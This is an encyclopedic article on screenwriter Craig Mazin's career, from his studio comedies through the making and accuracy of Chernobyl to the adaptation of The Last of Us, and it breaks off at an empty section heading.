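# Craig Mazin's career as a screenwriter and showrunner

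## Education, first jobs and film comedies

Craig Mazin (born April 8, 1971) is an American screenwriter, producer and director. He created *Chernobyl* (2019), HBO's limited series about the 1986 nuclear disaster. He then created HBO's *The Last of Us* (2023 onward) with Neil Druckmann, head of the game studio Naughty Dog, adapting Druckmann's video game. He has worked on both series as showrunner, the person with overall creative charge of a television series. Before these series, he spent about twenty years writing comedies for film studios, including two *Scary Movie* sequels and two *Hangover* sequels. He also co-hosts the screenwriting podcast *Scriptnotes* and once sat on the board of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers.

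### From pre-med to Disney

Mazin planned to be a doctor. At sixteen he spent a summer volunteering in a medical examiner's office, and he arrived at Princeton University intending to go into neurosurgery. In an August 2025 interview with the Television Academy Foundation, he traced his change of mind to a job on a college radio show, *American Focus*, for which he interviewed Lorne Michaels, the producer of *Saturday Night Live*. The Golden Globes' 2019 interview *Craig Mazin is a Puzzle Solver* gives a less dramatic account: his middle-class background pointed to college and then a profession, and at some point he realised he did not want to go to medical school. He graduated in 1992 with a degree in psychology.

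The Foundation, the charitable arm of the academy that awards the Emmys, had also placed him as an intern at Fox Broadcasting, where he sat in on meetings with Barry Diller, Peter Chernin and other senior executives. "It's why I have a career," he said of the internship. He was talking to the organisation that ran it, so he may have been generous, but the internship does seem to have turned a vague wish to work in television into a plan.

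Mazin moved to Los Angeles after college with no money and no contacts, looking for a safe job, and found one in advertising. A jokey Halloween memo he wrote at his agency led to his first writing job, which was in promotion. He told the Golden Globes interviewer that the work taught him concision, because a thirty-second spot has to introduce an idea, give it room and conclude it. By the mid-1990s he was a marketing executive at Walt Disney Pictures, writing and producing campaigns for the studio's films. In 1995 he and his writing partner, Greg Erb, brought Disney an idea for a script, and the studio agreed to make it. It became *RocketMan* (1997), a comedy about a hapless software designer on the first crewed flight to Mars.

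### How writing for hire works

*RocketMan* started from the writers' own idea, but much of Mazin's later film work was for hire, writing or rewriting scripts that a studio commissions and owns. The studio usually begins with something it already controls, such as a novel, a comic-book character or a hit that could have a sequel. It hears pitches, picks a writer and signs a contract for a set number of drafts. After each draft, the executives and producers give notes, and the director and the star may too. If the studio is still unhappy, or a new director wants a different film, it hires another writer to rewrite the script, and it does not need the first writer's permission because it owns the drafts.

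John August, the screenwriter who co-hosts *Scriptnotes* with Mazin, has described his own experience of this. He was writing a film about the superhero Shazam for Warner Bros., and conceived it as a comedy like *Big*. After the studio's *Speed Racer* flopped and its much darker *The Dark Knight* became a huge hit, the executives wanted something harder. August thought they were drawing the wrong lesson, and pointed to *Iron Man*, most of which is a comic origin story. He lost the argument but still owed one draft under his contract, so he wrote the film they had asked for, with far more of the villain in it.

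When several writers have worked on a film, the Guild has the final say on who receives screen credit under the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the contract that sets writers' minimum pay and working terms. The studio sends every writer who worked on the project a notice of the credits it proposes. If a writer objects, three other Guild members, whose names stay secret, read the drafts and rule. On an adaptation, a writer generally needs to have contributed more than a third of the final screenplay. On an original script, a writer who came in later needs half, which protects the original writer. The ruling also affects writers' income, because residuals (payments for later uses of a film) go to the credited writers.

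*Scary Movie 4 (2006)*, a post on the film blog cinematicfbombs (2023), lists that film's writers as Mazin & Jim Abrahams & Pat Proft. The ampersands indicate that the three wrote as a team, whereas "and" would indicate that they worked on different drafts.

A showrunner has more power than a film screenwriter. On a film, the director runs the set, and the studio can replace the writer before or during the shoot. On a series, the showrunner commissions and rewrites scripts, helps choose the directors and cast, and supervises the editing, answering to the network. Mazin spent his film years in the screenwriter's weaker position. He described the attitude this produced in *Chernobyl Was the Easiest Thing Craig Mazin Has Ever Written*, an August 2019 Vulture interview, saying that if you hired him, "my obligation was to make you happy."

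### The films

The grosses below are worldwide and approximate. The first two films earned nearly all their money in North America.

| Film | Mazin's role | Other writers | Gross | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RocketMan* (1997) | Co-writer | Greg Erb | $15m | Mostly negative |
| *Senseless* (1998) | Co-writer | Greg Erb | $13m | Mostly negative |
| *The Specials* (2000) | Director, co-producer | James Gunn (sole writer) | Negligible | Mixed |
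| *Scary Movie 3* (2003) | Co-writer | Pat Proft | $221m | Mixed to negative |
| *Scary Movie 4* (2006) | Co-writer, producer | Jim Abrahams, Pat Proft | $178m | Mixed to negative |
| *Superhero Movie* (2008) | Writer, director, producer | None | $71m | Negative |
| *The Hangover Part II* (2011) | Co-writer | Scot Armstrong, Todd Phillips | $587m | Mostly negative |
| *Identity Thief* (2013) | Screenplay, shared story credit | Jerry Eeten (story) | $174m | Mostly negative |
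| *The Hangover Part III* (2013) | Co-writer | Todd Phillips | $362m | Negative |
| *The Huntsman: Winter's War* (2016) | Co-writer | Evan Spiliotopoulos | $165m | Mostly negative |

According to the Austin Film Festival's speaker biography, *Craig Mazin*, his films have earned more than $1 billion in cinemas, but the total in the table is nearly $1.8 billion. More than half of that came from the two *Hangover* sequels, which followed a hit written by other people. Critics liked almost none of this work, but studios kept hiring him, perhaps because they wanted scripts they could shoot and sell on schedule.

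The Wayans family made the first two *Scary Movie* films, which spoof horror hits, for Dimension Films. In Film Courage's *Director David Zucker Responds To Scary Movie Controversy*, Zucker, who made *Airplane!* with his brother Jerry and Jim Abrahams, says that the head of Dimension, Bob Weinstein, thought the Wayanses were asking for too much money, let them go and offered him the third film. Zucker says there was no script, so he recruited Mazin and Proft to write one. He heard about the negotiation from Weinstein, so his account of it is second-hand and gives only one side. Marlon Wayans, who had starred in Mazin's *Senseless*, has since complained that the family was robbed of the series. The grievance has lasted. Beame (2026) explains in *Scary Movie and the Wayans’ Spoof Empire* that the family disowned the three films made without them and pointedly left the number off the sixth.

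Zucker ranks *Scary Movie 3* among his three best films. Inverse's 2023 retrospective, *You Won’t Believe What Movie The Last of Us Creator Wrote*, instead criticizes its casual misogyny and racism and blames it for setting a standard of mediocrity that later spoofs followed. Audiences tired of those spoofs. In Scriptnotes' *Reviving the Spoof Movie* (2025), August counted ten spoof releases worldwide between 2013 and 2024, down from 34 in the decade before. Mazin had moved on from spoofs by then. He had been executive producer of *School for Scoundrels* (2006), directed by Todd Phillips, who later wrote the *Hangover* sequels with him.

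Mazin chose the jobs for practical reasons rather than prestige. In FilmFreeway's *Craig Mazin on His Fan-First Approach to ‘The Last of Us’* (2025), he explained that he had a family to support and thought he would get better as more of his scripts were produced, "because it's in the making of things that you really learn."

### Work without a credit

Mazin's screen credits leave out a good part of his work. In *‘Chernobyl’ Creator Craig Mazin on His New HBO Miniseries*, Topel (2019) mentions plenty of uncredited work on Hollywood blockbusters, and Mazin told Vulture that he had written "movies you don't see my name on." Neither names the films. For most of his film career, the Guild's rules gave no recognition to writers who fell short of the threshold for a credit, so a month of rewriting could leave no public record.

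In the early 2020s the Guild added a lesser credit, "additional literary material", for writers who worked on a film but did not earn a "written by" or "screenplay by" credit. Mazin has it on *Dune: Part Two* (2024), *Wicked* (2024) and *Wicked: For Good* (2025). The credit shows that he wrote something for each film, but not how much or whether any of his lines survived. A writer who restructured a whole act gets the same credit as one who polished two scenes, so the credit alone does not justify calling him a co-writer of *Wicked*.

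In February 2020 the trade press named Mazin as the writer of *Borderlands*, Lionsgate's film of the video game series, with Eli Roth directing. By 2023 his name was no longer on the project, and the script was credited to Roth and an unfamiliar name, Joe Crombie. Reports followed that Crombie was a pseudonym for Mazin. In July 2023 Mazin told Variety that the reports were false and that he was not a credited writer on the film. How much of his work, if any, reached the screen is still unknown.

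### Was *Scary Movie 3* harder to write than *Chernobyl*?

In WNYC's radio interview *Writing Scary Movie 3 was “vastly harder” than writing Chernobyl* (2025), Mazin made the comparison in the title and argued that it takes a smart person to write dumb comedy. He had expressed a similar view before *Chernobyl* aired and brought him Emmys. In The Credits' *Craig Mazin on Getting the Details Right for the Shocking Chernobyl*, from the spring of 2019, he called comedy "a viciously hard thing to do" and said nothing was harder to write.

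In his fullest explanation, Mazin told Vulture that a comedy has to repeatedly force an involuntary physical response out of people. He said a drama has succeeded if it makes its audience cry once, at the end, but a comedy that gets only one laugh at the end is a disaster. "Comedy is anti-crying, three times a minute," he said. He added that the writer must also be transgressive and still understand character.

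*Scary Movie 3* spoofs a scene from the horror film *The Ring* (2002), in which a dead girl crawls dripping out of a television set and kills whoever watched her videotape. In the spoof, the girl comes out in front of Brenda, the heroine's best friend. Brenda calls to the next room that the TV is leaking, objects to the mess on the floor, then picks a fight with the ghost and loses.

The first joke is only a few words long, but it depends on several things. The audience has to know *The Ring*. The ghost has to be frightening, because Brenda's irritation is only funny next to real dread. Zucker said in Rotten Tomatoes' *Scary Movie 4*, a 2006 interview, that "the scarier it is, the funnier it is." Brenda has to be cross, not amused, which follows Zucker's standing direction to actors to do the dramatic acting and let the script be funny. No Film School's *7 Lessons from the Man Who Ruled Spoofs*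 also includes "Don't acknowledge the joke" among the rules of spoof. The line has to suit Brenda, who would argue with anybody. Another laugh is then due within seconds, and it has to leave enough fear for the rest of the scene.

If any one of these fails, the audience sits in silence. Dan Gregor and Doug Mand, who co-wrote the 2025 *Naked Gun*, told Scriptnotes that they saw this happen in test screenings, where younger viewers who had never seen a spoof spent the first five minutes wondering what was going on. The scene supports the point Mazin argues most strongly, that a comedy has to pass many pass-or-fail tests in public. In a drama, a weak scene can pass without anyone in the room noticing, including the writer.

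This doesn't quite show that comedy is "vastly" harder to write than drama, because his two examples differ in more than genre. *Scary Movie 3* was a sequel he was hired to write, and Mazin told Vulture that sequels are the hardest things to write because everybody involved has demands. With *Chernobyl* he had no deadline, no budget to write to and no star to please. By contrast, Zucker told Rotten Tomatoes that the team had nine months from conception to release for the next *Scary Movie*. They had planned to build the film on *The Ring Two*, but audiences forgot that film almost at once, so they had to wait for *War of the Worlds* with their own release date already fixed. They added a *Brokeback Mountain* scene during the shoot without knowing whether anyone would laugh. Writing a drama that way would be miserable too. For a fair comparison, Mazin would need a comedy he wrote with the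 freedom he had on *Chernobyl*, but he didn't offer one.

Writing comedies gave Mazin the habit of answering to an audience. He told FilmFreeway that he applies this discipline to drama as much as he can, to avoid being self-indulgent or boring. He told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that if you write feature comedies for long enough, "you become a specialist", but by the mid-2010s his success had given him enough money and standing to risk something else.

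## How Chernobyl was pitched, written and received

### Leaving comedy

By about 2014, much of the work that studios offered Mazin was repairing scripts. In The Spokesman-Review's *‘The Last of Us’ Continues Craig Mazin’s Hollywood Ascent*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times profile, he recalled executives asking whether somebody could get a script "from a C-plus to a B-minus." He decided, "I'm better than the work I'm being offered." Other screenwriters agreed. David Benioff and D.B. Weiss, the creators of *Game of Thrones*, had relied for years on his advice about their scripts, and Mazin saw an "enormous gap" between his friends' view of him and the industry's.

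He sounded more casual in Backstage's *Why Craig Mazin Went From Writing ‘The Hangover’ Sequels*, an interview from the time of *Chernobyl*, where he said he moved from comedy to drama because of "a bit of fatigue." He gave the bolder explanation later, after two hits had proved him right. In both interviews he complained that people with money want comedy writers to keep writing comedy. He thought most comedy writers could write drama.

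### The pitch and the money

Mazin got the idea for *Chernobyl* from a news article. According to the Television Academy's *Power to the People* (2019), the article described the structure that engineers were building over the reactor that exploded in April 1986 at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. Mazin knew that the plant had blown up but didn't know why. He read about it for about two and a half years while he wrote and rewrote films for a living.

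Mazin told The Credits that he used scientific reports, blueprints, audio recordings and books by Soviet scientists who had worked on the cleanup. He also drew heavily on *Voices from Chernobyl*, a book of interviews by the Belarusian writer Svetlana Alexievich, including for the story of the firefighter Vasily Ignatenko and his pregnant wife, Lyudmilla. In The Moscow Times' *A Talk With Chernobyl Producer Craig Mazin* (2025), he describes going inside the plant and standing in the pump room of Reactor 3 with the dosimeters beeping, where his guides let him stay for about a minute.

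Mazin thought the story was too long for a film and wrong for an open-ended series, so he settled on a limited series, which tells one complete story in a fixed number of episodes. To sell it, he needed help from Carolyn Strauss, a former HBO programming executive who had become a producer on *Game of Thrones*. She joined as producer and took the idea to Kary Antholis, who ran HBO's miniseries department. Antholis had doubts about Mazin's credits and about spending HBO's money on a Russian story, but he agreed to the meeting because Strauss had asked.

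HBO's first reaction was that the subject belonged in a public television documentary. As Antholis recalled it to the Television Academy, Mazin pitched *Chernobyl* as a horror film, a war movie, a political thriller and a courtroom drama, a list of popular genres that directly answered that worry. Mazin added that the disaster had been hours away from becoming far worse and devastating millions of lives, a claim that critics later attacked. Antholis called his presentation "the best pitch I've heard in 25 years of listening to pitches." It reflects Mazin's earlier work writing advertising campaigns for Disney.

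HBO risked little at first. Mazin told Topel that his deal covered one script and a show bible, a document that lays out the characters and story of the whole series. The bible helped because most of the main characters do not appear in the first episode. Antholis also persuaded Sky, the British broadcaster, to co-produce. The series cost about $40 million, only $15 million of it from HBO's programming budget. The two companies announced it in July 2017. HBO eventually gave it a Monday night slot instead of its prime Sunday one, and people kept telling Mazin that nobody would watch.

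### Why the explosion comes first and its cause last

The first episode opens with Valery Legasov, the chemist who advised the Soviet government on the disaster, recording his account of it and then hanging himself. The episode then goes back two years to the night of the explosion and follows the control room, the firefighters and the townspeople who come out to look. The second episode introduces the scientists and politicians, and ends with three men in the dark, flooded basement, trying to drain it. In the third, miners dig under the reactor while firefighters and operators die in a Moscow hospital. In the fourth, one group of conscripts shoots abandoned pets and another clears radioactive debris from the roof in ninety-second shifts. The fifth takes place at the trial of three plant managers, with flashbacks to the hours before the explosion. Mazin told Topel that he kept changing the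 view because he never wanted anyone to feel comfortable.

A more conventional script would have started with the staff arriving for work and ended the first hour with the explosion. In *HBO's Chernobyl Creator Craig Mazin Explains Why They Told The Story "Backwards"* (2019), Mazin said he wasn't sure he would care about these people's decisions before he had seen the disaster they led to. He also did not want to "just make homework" (JOE, 2019). He expected viewers to be much more curious about the cause once they had watched people suffer the consequences.

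The order also creates a mystery. In the third episode, the dying operators tell an investigator that the reactor exploded after they pressed its emergency shutdown button, which everyone believes is impossible. In the fourth, she learns that a design flaw makes the button briefly speed up the nuclear reaction, but the full explanation comes only in the finale.

### How the courtroom scene explains the reactor

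Legasov has to explain the accident to a court of non-physicists, so he starts with the basics. In the speech, which appears in American Rhetoric's *Valery Legasov Explains in Court How an RBMK Reactor Works*, he says that reactivity, which generates the power, either goes up or down, and that all the operators do is keep it in balance. As he talks, he sets out red cards for anything that raises reactivity and blue cards for anything that lowers it.

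Uranium fuel is red, because each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The boron control rods are blue, and he compares them to the brakes on a car. Cooling water is also blue, but it boils as it takes heat out of the core, and steam is red. Steam increases reactivity, an effect physicists call a positive void coefficient, and the added reactivity produces more heat and more steam. This would be a vicious circle, except that fuel becomes less reactive as it gets hotter. That adds another blue card, so the cards balance and the reactor can power a city.

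Legasov then explains the role of xenon, which uranium produces as it splits and which lowers reactivity. At full power, the reactor burns xenon away before it causes problems. On the day of the accident, the staff had reduced power for a safety test, but Kiev needed electricity, so they had to hold the reactor at half power for ten hours, and xenon built up in the core. By 12:28 a.m. the reactor had stalled, and Legasov says he doesn't blame anyone who can't see how a stalled reactor could explode within the hour.

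In Legasov's account, the reactor exploded because the blue cards, which stand for the things that lower reactivity, disappeared. To get the power back, the operators pulled out almost all the control rods. When they began the test, the pumps slowed, so less water reached the core and more of it turned to steam. The rising power burned off the xenon. At 1:23:40 the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov, pressed AZ-5, the button that sends all the rods back in. In the subtitles of Amara's *Chernobyl (2019) Nuclear Reactor Explosion Scene*, Legasov then says that the rods are made of boron, "but not the tips." The tips are graphite, which raises reactivity, and they go in first, so pressing the button briefly sped up the reaction it was meant to stop. The reactor exploded five seconds later.

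In WashU's *The cost of lies*, the nuclear scientist Lee Sobotka and the environmental studies lecturer Suzanne Loui, both of Washington University in St. Louis, call this account of the reactor's failure "masterfully done." They also explain a step that Legasov skips. About 6.5% of fissions produce iodine-135, which decays into xenon with a half-life of 6.6 hours. When operators cut the power, the iodine already in the core keeps turning into xenon, but too few neutrons remain to destroy it. That is why the delay was so dangerous, and why operators would normally wait a few days before restarting. Sobotka and Loui add that scientists still cannot fully simulate the accident, so Legasov's certainty is partly a dramatic convenience.

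The scene seems to have worked for ordinary viewers. Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear weapons writing in the *American Historical Review*, asked friends and colleagues what had interested them in the series. They had known almost nothing about Chernobyl and told him the series had explained the technical side in language they could follow. He admits that this was not a systematic survey, but he knows how hard the accident is to explain, since many histories of it start with a complex diagram of the reactor.

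### Johan Renck's direction

Mazin wrote all five episodes and Johan Renck directed them. Renck, a Swedish director, had worked on *Breaking Bad*, but Spin described him as best known for his music videos. He was living in Stockholm when the radioactive cloud reached Sweden. He told the Television Academy that when he read the script he asked how much of it was real, and Mazin said all of it. That was an exaggeration, as one of the three leads is invented. Renck had previously believed a filmmaker could bend the truth, but he came to insist on sticking to it.

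The director, Johan Renck, filmed mainly in Lithuania. A housing district in Vilnius stood in for Pripyat, the plant workers' town, and a closed power station with the same type of reactor stood in for Chernobyl. Early on, Renck and Mazin gave up on Russian accents because the actors at auditions were performing the accent instead of the character. Mazin had written the leads for Jared Harris, Stellan Skarsgård and Emily Watson, and all three accepted.

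The script did not include one of the gentlest moments in the finale, when Boris Shcherbina, the dying government official played by Skarsgård, notices a little green worm crawling on him. Mazin talked about the shot and his admiration for Renck and Skarsgård in his interview with the Television Academy Foundation.

### The lesson Mazin intended

The series begins with Legasov asking, "What is the cost of lies?" For Mazin, the danger lay in lying, arrogance and the suppression of criticism, and he has said repeatedly that *Chernobyl* is not an argument against nuclear power. He described it to Slate as "anti-Soviet government, and it is anti-lie, and it is pro-human being," according to World Nuclear News' *The drama and the facts about Chernobyl*. He told Topel that nuclear power in the West is very safe, and compared the Soviet habit of denial with the rejection of experts on climate change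 and vaccines.

The history of the reactor supports Mazin's main point. Sobotka and Loui note that similar reactors had already suffered power surges, at least one of which badly damaged the core. Soviet officials played down such failures and kept the knowledge to themselves, so the men in the control room did not know what their shutdown button could do.

Some viewers may have taken a different lesson from the series, however. Wellerstein worries that its mistakes about radiation will affect how people see nuclear power in general, and could make a future emergency worse by increasing panic. Mazin cannot answer that concern by citing his intentions, because viewers can remember frightening images after they have forgotten the speeches.

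### How accurate is it?

Mazin's rule was that he could change a fact if he couldn't tell the story otherwise, but never to make it scarier or more dramatic. Some of his changes fit that rule better than others.

Ulana Khomyuk, the nuclear physicist whom Watson plays, is fictional. She represents the many scientists who investigated the accident, as the epilogue tells viewers. Henry Fountain, a New York Times science writer, objected that viewers could think Legasov and Shcherbina had run the whole response with her help. Wellerstein doubts that many people care about a composite character. The journalist Adam Higginbotham, who wrote the history *Midnight in Chernobyl*, makes the more serious point that nobody had to uncover the truth, because many nuclear scientists already knew about the reactor's faults. Mazin held back the cause of the accident, so he needed a character to investigate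 it. He partly corrects the impression that the faults were unknown in the fourth episode, when Legasov admits that a colleague had warned the Kremlin ten years earlier.

The trial is real, but Legasov did not testify, so Mazin invented his speech with the cards. The series has three defendants, while a 1987 *Daily Mail* headline cited by Gale (2019), a publisher of historical archives, refers to the "Chernobyl Six." Gale finds it surprising that a drama so concerned with truth departs from it at such a crucial point, but accepts the scene as a tribute to Legasov. Mazin also moved Legasov's suicide by a day, to the anniversary of the explosion, and left out his wife and children. He told Topel that he "just didn't have the narrative space" for the family, and that viewers were free to disagree.

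The treatment of radiation is harder to defend. In the second episode, the scientists warn of a steam explosion of several megatons, the force of a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein says there was no such risk. Mazin based the warning on a claim by the Belarusian physicist Vassili Nesterenko, and kept it even though the production's physics advisers could not confirm it was plausible. The warning raised the stakes, as it had in the pitch, but keeping it seems to break his rule.

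The series also suggests that Lyudmilla Ignatenko's baby died because it absorbed radiation from her husband, a firefighter, and so saved her life. Wellerstein explains that once hospital staff had undressed and washed him, he could not have given his wife a significant dose, and that a fetus does not protect its mother by absorbing radiation. Mazin took the idea from Alexievich's book, and Lyudmilla believed it. But in the series Khomyuk, a physicist, states it as fact, so viewers have no reason to treat it as a grieving woman's belief. Lyudmilla later said that reporters had hounded her and people had blamed her for endangering the child. She also said she never gave permission for the series to use her story. HBO and Sky replied that they had been in contact with her throughout and she had not objected.

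The epilogue says that none of the spectators on a railway bridge reportedly survived, which Sobotka and Loui call an urban legend. The series is more careful about the total number of deaths. Mazin told The Moscow Times that most estimates fall between 4,000 and 90,000 and that nobody can truly know. World Nuclear News cites a United Nations scientific committee's figure of fewer than 100 deaths from radiation so far. The historian Kate Brown disputes such low figures in *Manual for Survival*, which the Institute for Policy Studies praised for challenging the idea that the accident killed only 54 people. Mazin's range fairly reflects that dispute.

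In the American Nuclear Society's *How HBO Got It Wrong On Chernobyl*, James Conca accuses the show's makers of choosing to talk to journalists, historians and anti-nuclear activists instead of scientists. But Mazin told The Credits that one of the first things he did was visit a nuclear physicist at the University of Southern California, and that he kept consulting scientists afterward. The Nesterenko case suggests that he sometimes chose the better story over their advice.

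Masha Gessen, a Russian-American journalist, praised the series in *The New Yorker* for recreating Soviet clothes and objects with unmatched accuracy, but thought it misunderstood Soviet power. In the second episode, Shcherbina threatens to have a helicopter pilot shot, but Gessen points out that officials had not been able to order executions like that since the 1930s. The NESS (2019), a sceptics' society, takes up another of Gessen's objections, that the scientists are unrealistically bold in standing up to authority. Yuliya Komska, who reviewed the series alongside Wellerstein, notes that it shows Lyudmilla struggling past cold officials, although her own account is full of kind strangers.

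Mazin rejected the charge that the story was too "Hollywood." He told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that nobody in it falls in love or goes on dates, and that the characters relate to one another like people "in a foxhole together." This doesn't answer Gessen, who objected to how the series portrayed Soviet officials' use of power. Mazin is more convincing when he says that the Soviet system is the villain and the Soviet people are the heroes, because the miners, soldiers and firefighters do come across as heroes.

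Oleksiy Breus, an engineer who worked at Chernobyl, thought the series unfairly made villains of the plant's managers. Its harshest portrait is of Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the safety test. Mazin had considered softening it, but Meduza's *He's not a man anymore but a reactor* (2019) reports that he cut two scenes about Dyatlov's son, who died of leukaemia at ten, years before the disaster. In the finale, Dyatlov seems slightly less to blame, because he too believed that the AZ-5 shutdown button would stop the reactor.

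Mazin discussed his changes in public while the series was still running. HBO released a podcast with each episode, in which the radio host Peter Sagal asked him "when and why he deviated from what really happened," in the words of the notes to HBO's *1:23:45* (2019). Mazin told Topel that a series about the dangers of narrative could not be guilty of the same thing, and that he didn't mind undermining his own story. The day after the finale, he announced that he would put the scripts online and posted a list of his sources. Few writers of historical drama do as much, but people who only watched the series never heard his explanations, and the podcast could not correct any mistakes that he and Sagal didn't recognise.

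Three nuclear historians, Klüppelberg, Evens and Gärdebo (2019), recommended the series in *Why Everyone Should Watch HBO's Chernobyl* after a screening inside a decommissioned reactor under Stockholm. Alexievich said it had completely changed how Belarusians saw the disaster. In Russia, the culture minister, whose father had worked on the cleanup, called it "masterfully made," while a small communist party wanted the authorities to prosecute the show's makers for libel.

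### Audience and awards

The first episode drew about 756,000 American viewers on May 6, 2019, and the last drew about 1.1 million, or 2.1 million after a week of recorded viewing. These figures exclude streaming. Wellerstein cites an HBO figure of more than eight million viewers by mid-June. Mazin later told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that 12 million people had watched, which he said made the series HBO's most popular limited series since *Band of Brothers* (2001).

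*Chernobyl* received 19 Emmy nominations and won ten. The Television Academy's awards database credits Mazin with two of the wins, one for writing and one for the series itself, as an executive producer.

| Award | Mazin's own wins | Other wins |
|---|---|---|
| Emmys | Writing; limited series (shared with five other producers) | Directing (Renck), cinematography, editing, music, production design, sound editing, sound mixing, visual effects |
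| Golden Globes | None | Limited series; supporting actor (Skarsgård) |
| BAFTA television and craft awards | None for writing (nominated) | Miniseries; leading actor (Harris); seven craft awards, including Renck's for directing |
| Peabody | None | The series |
| Writers Guild | Original long-form writing | None |
| Producers Guild | Limited series (shared with the same five) | None |
| Directors Guild | None | Renck |

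Mazin also won writing prizes from Britain's Royal Television Society and Broadcasting Press Guild. HBO, which had first paid him for a single script, now let him choose what to make next.

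## The Last of Us and the projects that followed

### From pitch to series order

After *Chernobyl* succeeded, Casey Bloys, HBO's head of programming, urged Mazin to pursue whatever excited him most. In the profile that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, Mazin recalled Bloys asking, "What makes you levitate?"

Mazin had been playing video games since the late 1970s, and in 2013 he bought a PlayStation to play *The Last of Us*, which he has played about twelve times. In the game, a fungal infection has turned much of humanity into zombie-like creatures. Joel, a smuggler who lost his daughter on the first night of the outbreak, has to take 14-year-old Ellie across the United States. She is immune, and a rebel group called the Fireflies hopes to make a cure from her. When Joel learns that the operation would kill her, he kills the Fireflies and their doctor, takes her away and lies to her about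 it.

In 2018 PlayStation Productions, which adapts Sony's games for the screen, offered Mazin a list of titles to choose from. *The Last of Us* was not available, because Druckmann and a film studio had been trying since 2014 to make it into a film. That project stalled, and the rights were free again by 2019. Shannon Woodward, an actor who knew both Mazin and Druckmann, introduced them that year. On July 3, a month after *Chernobyl* ended, Druckmann showed Mazin unfinished scenes from the game's sequel. They agreed that the story needed the length of a television series, and about a week later they pitched it to HBO. Mazin told Bloys he had found the thing that made him levitate and begged him to buy it.

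Bloys did not play video games and knew how badly Hollywood had adapted them. He was betting on Mazin. "It's always going to be a leap of faith until you see it," he said. HBO had a tradition of letting writers follow a success with whatever they liked. Alan Ball, for example, had gone from *Six Feet Under*, about a family of undertakers, to *True Blood*, about vampires.

HBO announced in March 2020 that it was developing *The Last of Us* and ordered the series that November. The first season cost HBO more than $150 million, according to The Spokesman-Review, over ten times what it had put into *Chernobyl*. The series also had to hold HBO's main Sunday night slot while the network's indebted parent company badly needed hits.

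### Who did what

Druckmann wrote the 2013 game and directed it with Bruce Straley. He wrote the sequel, *The Last of Us Part II* (2020), with Halley Gross. On the series he and Mazin shared the titles of creator and showrunner, but Mazin did more of the daily work. Druckmann spent several months travelling between Los Angeles and the production in Calgary, found that he was neglecting his job at Naughty Dog, and went home and advised remotely.

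Mazin wrote six of the first season's nine episodes alone and co-wrote the first and last with Druckmann, who wrote the seventh alone. Mazin also directed the first episode, and Druckmann directed the second. HBO had previously announced two other directors for the first episode. Johan Renck, who had directed Mazin's *Chernobyl*, dropped out because the pandemic disrupted his schedule, and the Russian director Kantemir Balagov left over creative differences.

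In the second season, Mazin wrote the first five episodes alone and the last two with Druckmann and Gross. He is the only credited writer on 11 of the 16 episodes so far, though almost all of them draw on characters and events that Druckmann created.

### When to keep the game and when to change it

Mazin compared adapting the game to adapting a novel, in which the events can change if the emotional beats stay the same. Druckmann was open to changes but wanted a strong reason for each one, and he and Mazin checked how it would affect later parts of the story. He cared most about the relationships and least about the action.

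The game's action was the obvious thing to cut. Players grow attached to Ellie over hours of sneaking and shooting because they are the ones keeping her alive, whereas viewers only watch Joel protect her. HBO encouraged the writers to replace some of the longer fights with scenes about the characters.

The game's player sees nearly everything from beside Joel or Ellie, but the series also follows other characters. It opens on a 1968 talk show, where a scientist warns that fungi could one day infect people on a large scale. Mazin took the idea for this scene from his approach to *Chernobyl*, since it suggests that people knew of the danger long before the disaster. The second episode begins in Jakarta, where a fungus expert examines an early victim and tells the government to bomb the city. The finale begins with Ellie's mother, who is bitten while in labour, a story that Druckmann had cut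 from the game.

The writers often kept the game's scenes of two people talking in a room, along with their dialogue. The first season ends as the game does, with Joel swearing that his lie is true and Ellie answering, "Okay."

Other changes were practical. In the game the fungus spreads through airborne spores, so the characters often wear gas masks, which would have covered the actors' faces. The writers replaced the spores with tendrils that connect the infected to one another over long distances. In the game's sequel, Ellie corners one of her enemies, Nora, in a hospital basement full of spores, where Nora becomes infected and Ellie breathes freely. The second season adapts that scene, so the writers had to bring the spores back. Druckmann wanted to think ahead about each change because of problems like this.

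Several critics praised the first season's departures from the game, and some thought the scenes that copied it most closely were among the weakest.

### Bill and Frank

The biggest departure is "Long, Long Time", the third episode of the first season, which Mazin wrote and Peter Hoar directed.

In the game, Joel takes Ellie to Lincoln, Massachusetts, because a survivalist named Bill owes him a favour and can find them a vehicle. Bill is alive, bad-tempered and alone, and he has filled the town with traps. He tells Joel that caring about another person only gets you killed. The three fight through the infected in search of a working car battery. They find one along with the body of Frank, Bill's former partner, who hanged himself after he was bitten while trying to leave. Frank left a note saying how much he hated Bill. The player never meets Frank alive, and the game only hints that the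 two men were a couple. Bill gives Joel a truck, considers the debt paid and tells him to go.

In the episode, Frank falls into one of Bill's traps a few years after the outbreak and persuades Bill to give him lunch. They both play the piano, Frank badly, and Frank stays for the rest of their lives. He contacts Joel and Joel's partner, Tess, by radio and invites them over, which annoys Bill. When Frank becomes terminally ill, he asks Bill to marry him and then help him die. Bill marries him, gives him poison and takes it himself. Joel and Ellie reach the house after both men have died and find a letter from Bill.

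Mazin changed nearly all the events but kept what they do for Joel. In both the game and the episode, Joel arrives on foot, leaves with a truck, and learns something from Bill about living with other people, but the lessons are opposite. In the game, Bill is a warning of what Joel could become if he shuts everybody out. In the episode, Bill writes in a letter that protecting Frank gave his life a purpose, and he leaves Joel his weapons and supplies so that Joel can protect Tess. Tess has just died, so Joel has already failed to protect her when he reads it. Only Ellie is left for him to protect, and he agrees to take her on. The game also has a note, but Frank writes it, and it expresses hatred instead of love.

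This would probably not have worked in the game, because the player would have little to do during an hour about other characters' marriage. A television season can more easily do without its leads for one episode. In the New York Times profile that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, Mazin said the story let him show a kind of love that gets little attention, "the love between committed adults that are not getting younger."

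The change meant that Ellie never meets Bill, so the series loses their bickering, which is some of the funniest material in the game. Some viewers also complained that the plot barely moved, and they were right, since Joel and Ellie do little more than get a truck and decide what to do next. Most critics still thought it the best episode of the season, and a few called it one of the best in television. Nick Offerman won an Emmy for playing Bill, Hoar won a Directors Guild award, and Mazin received an Emmy nomination for the script.

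### Joel's death and "The Price"

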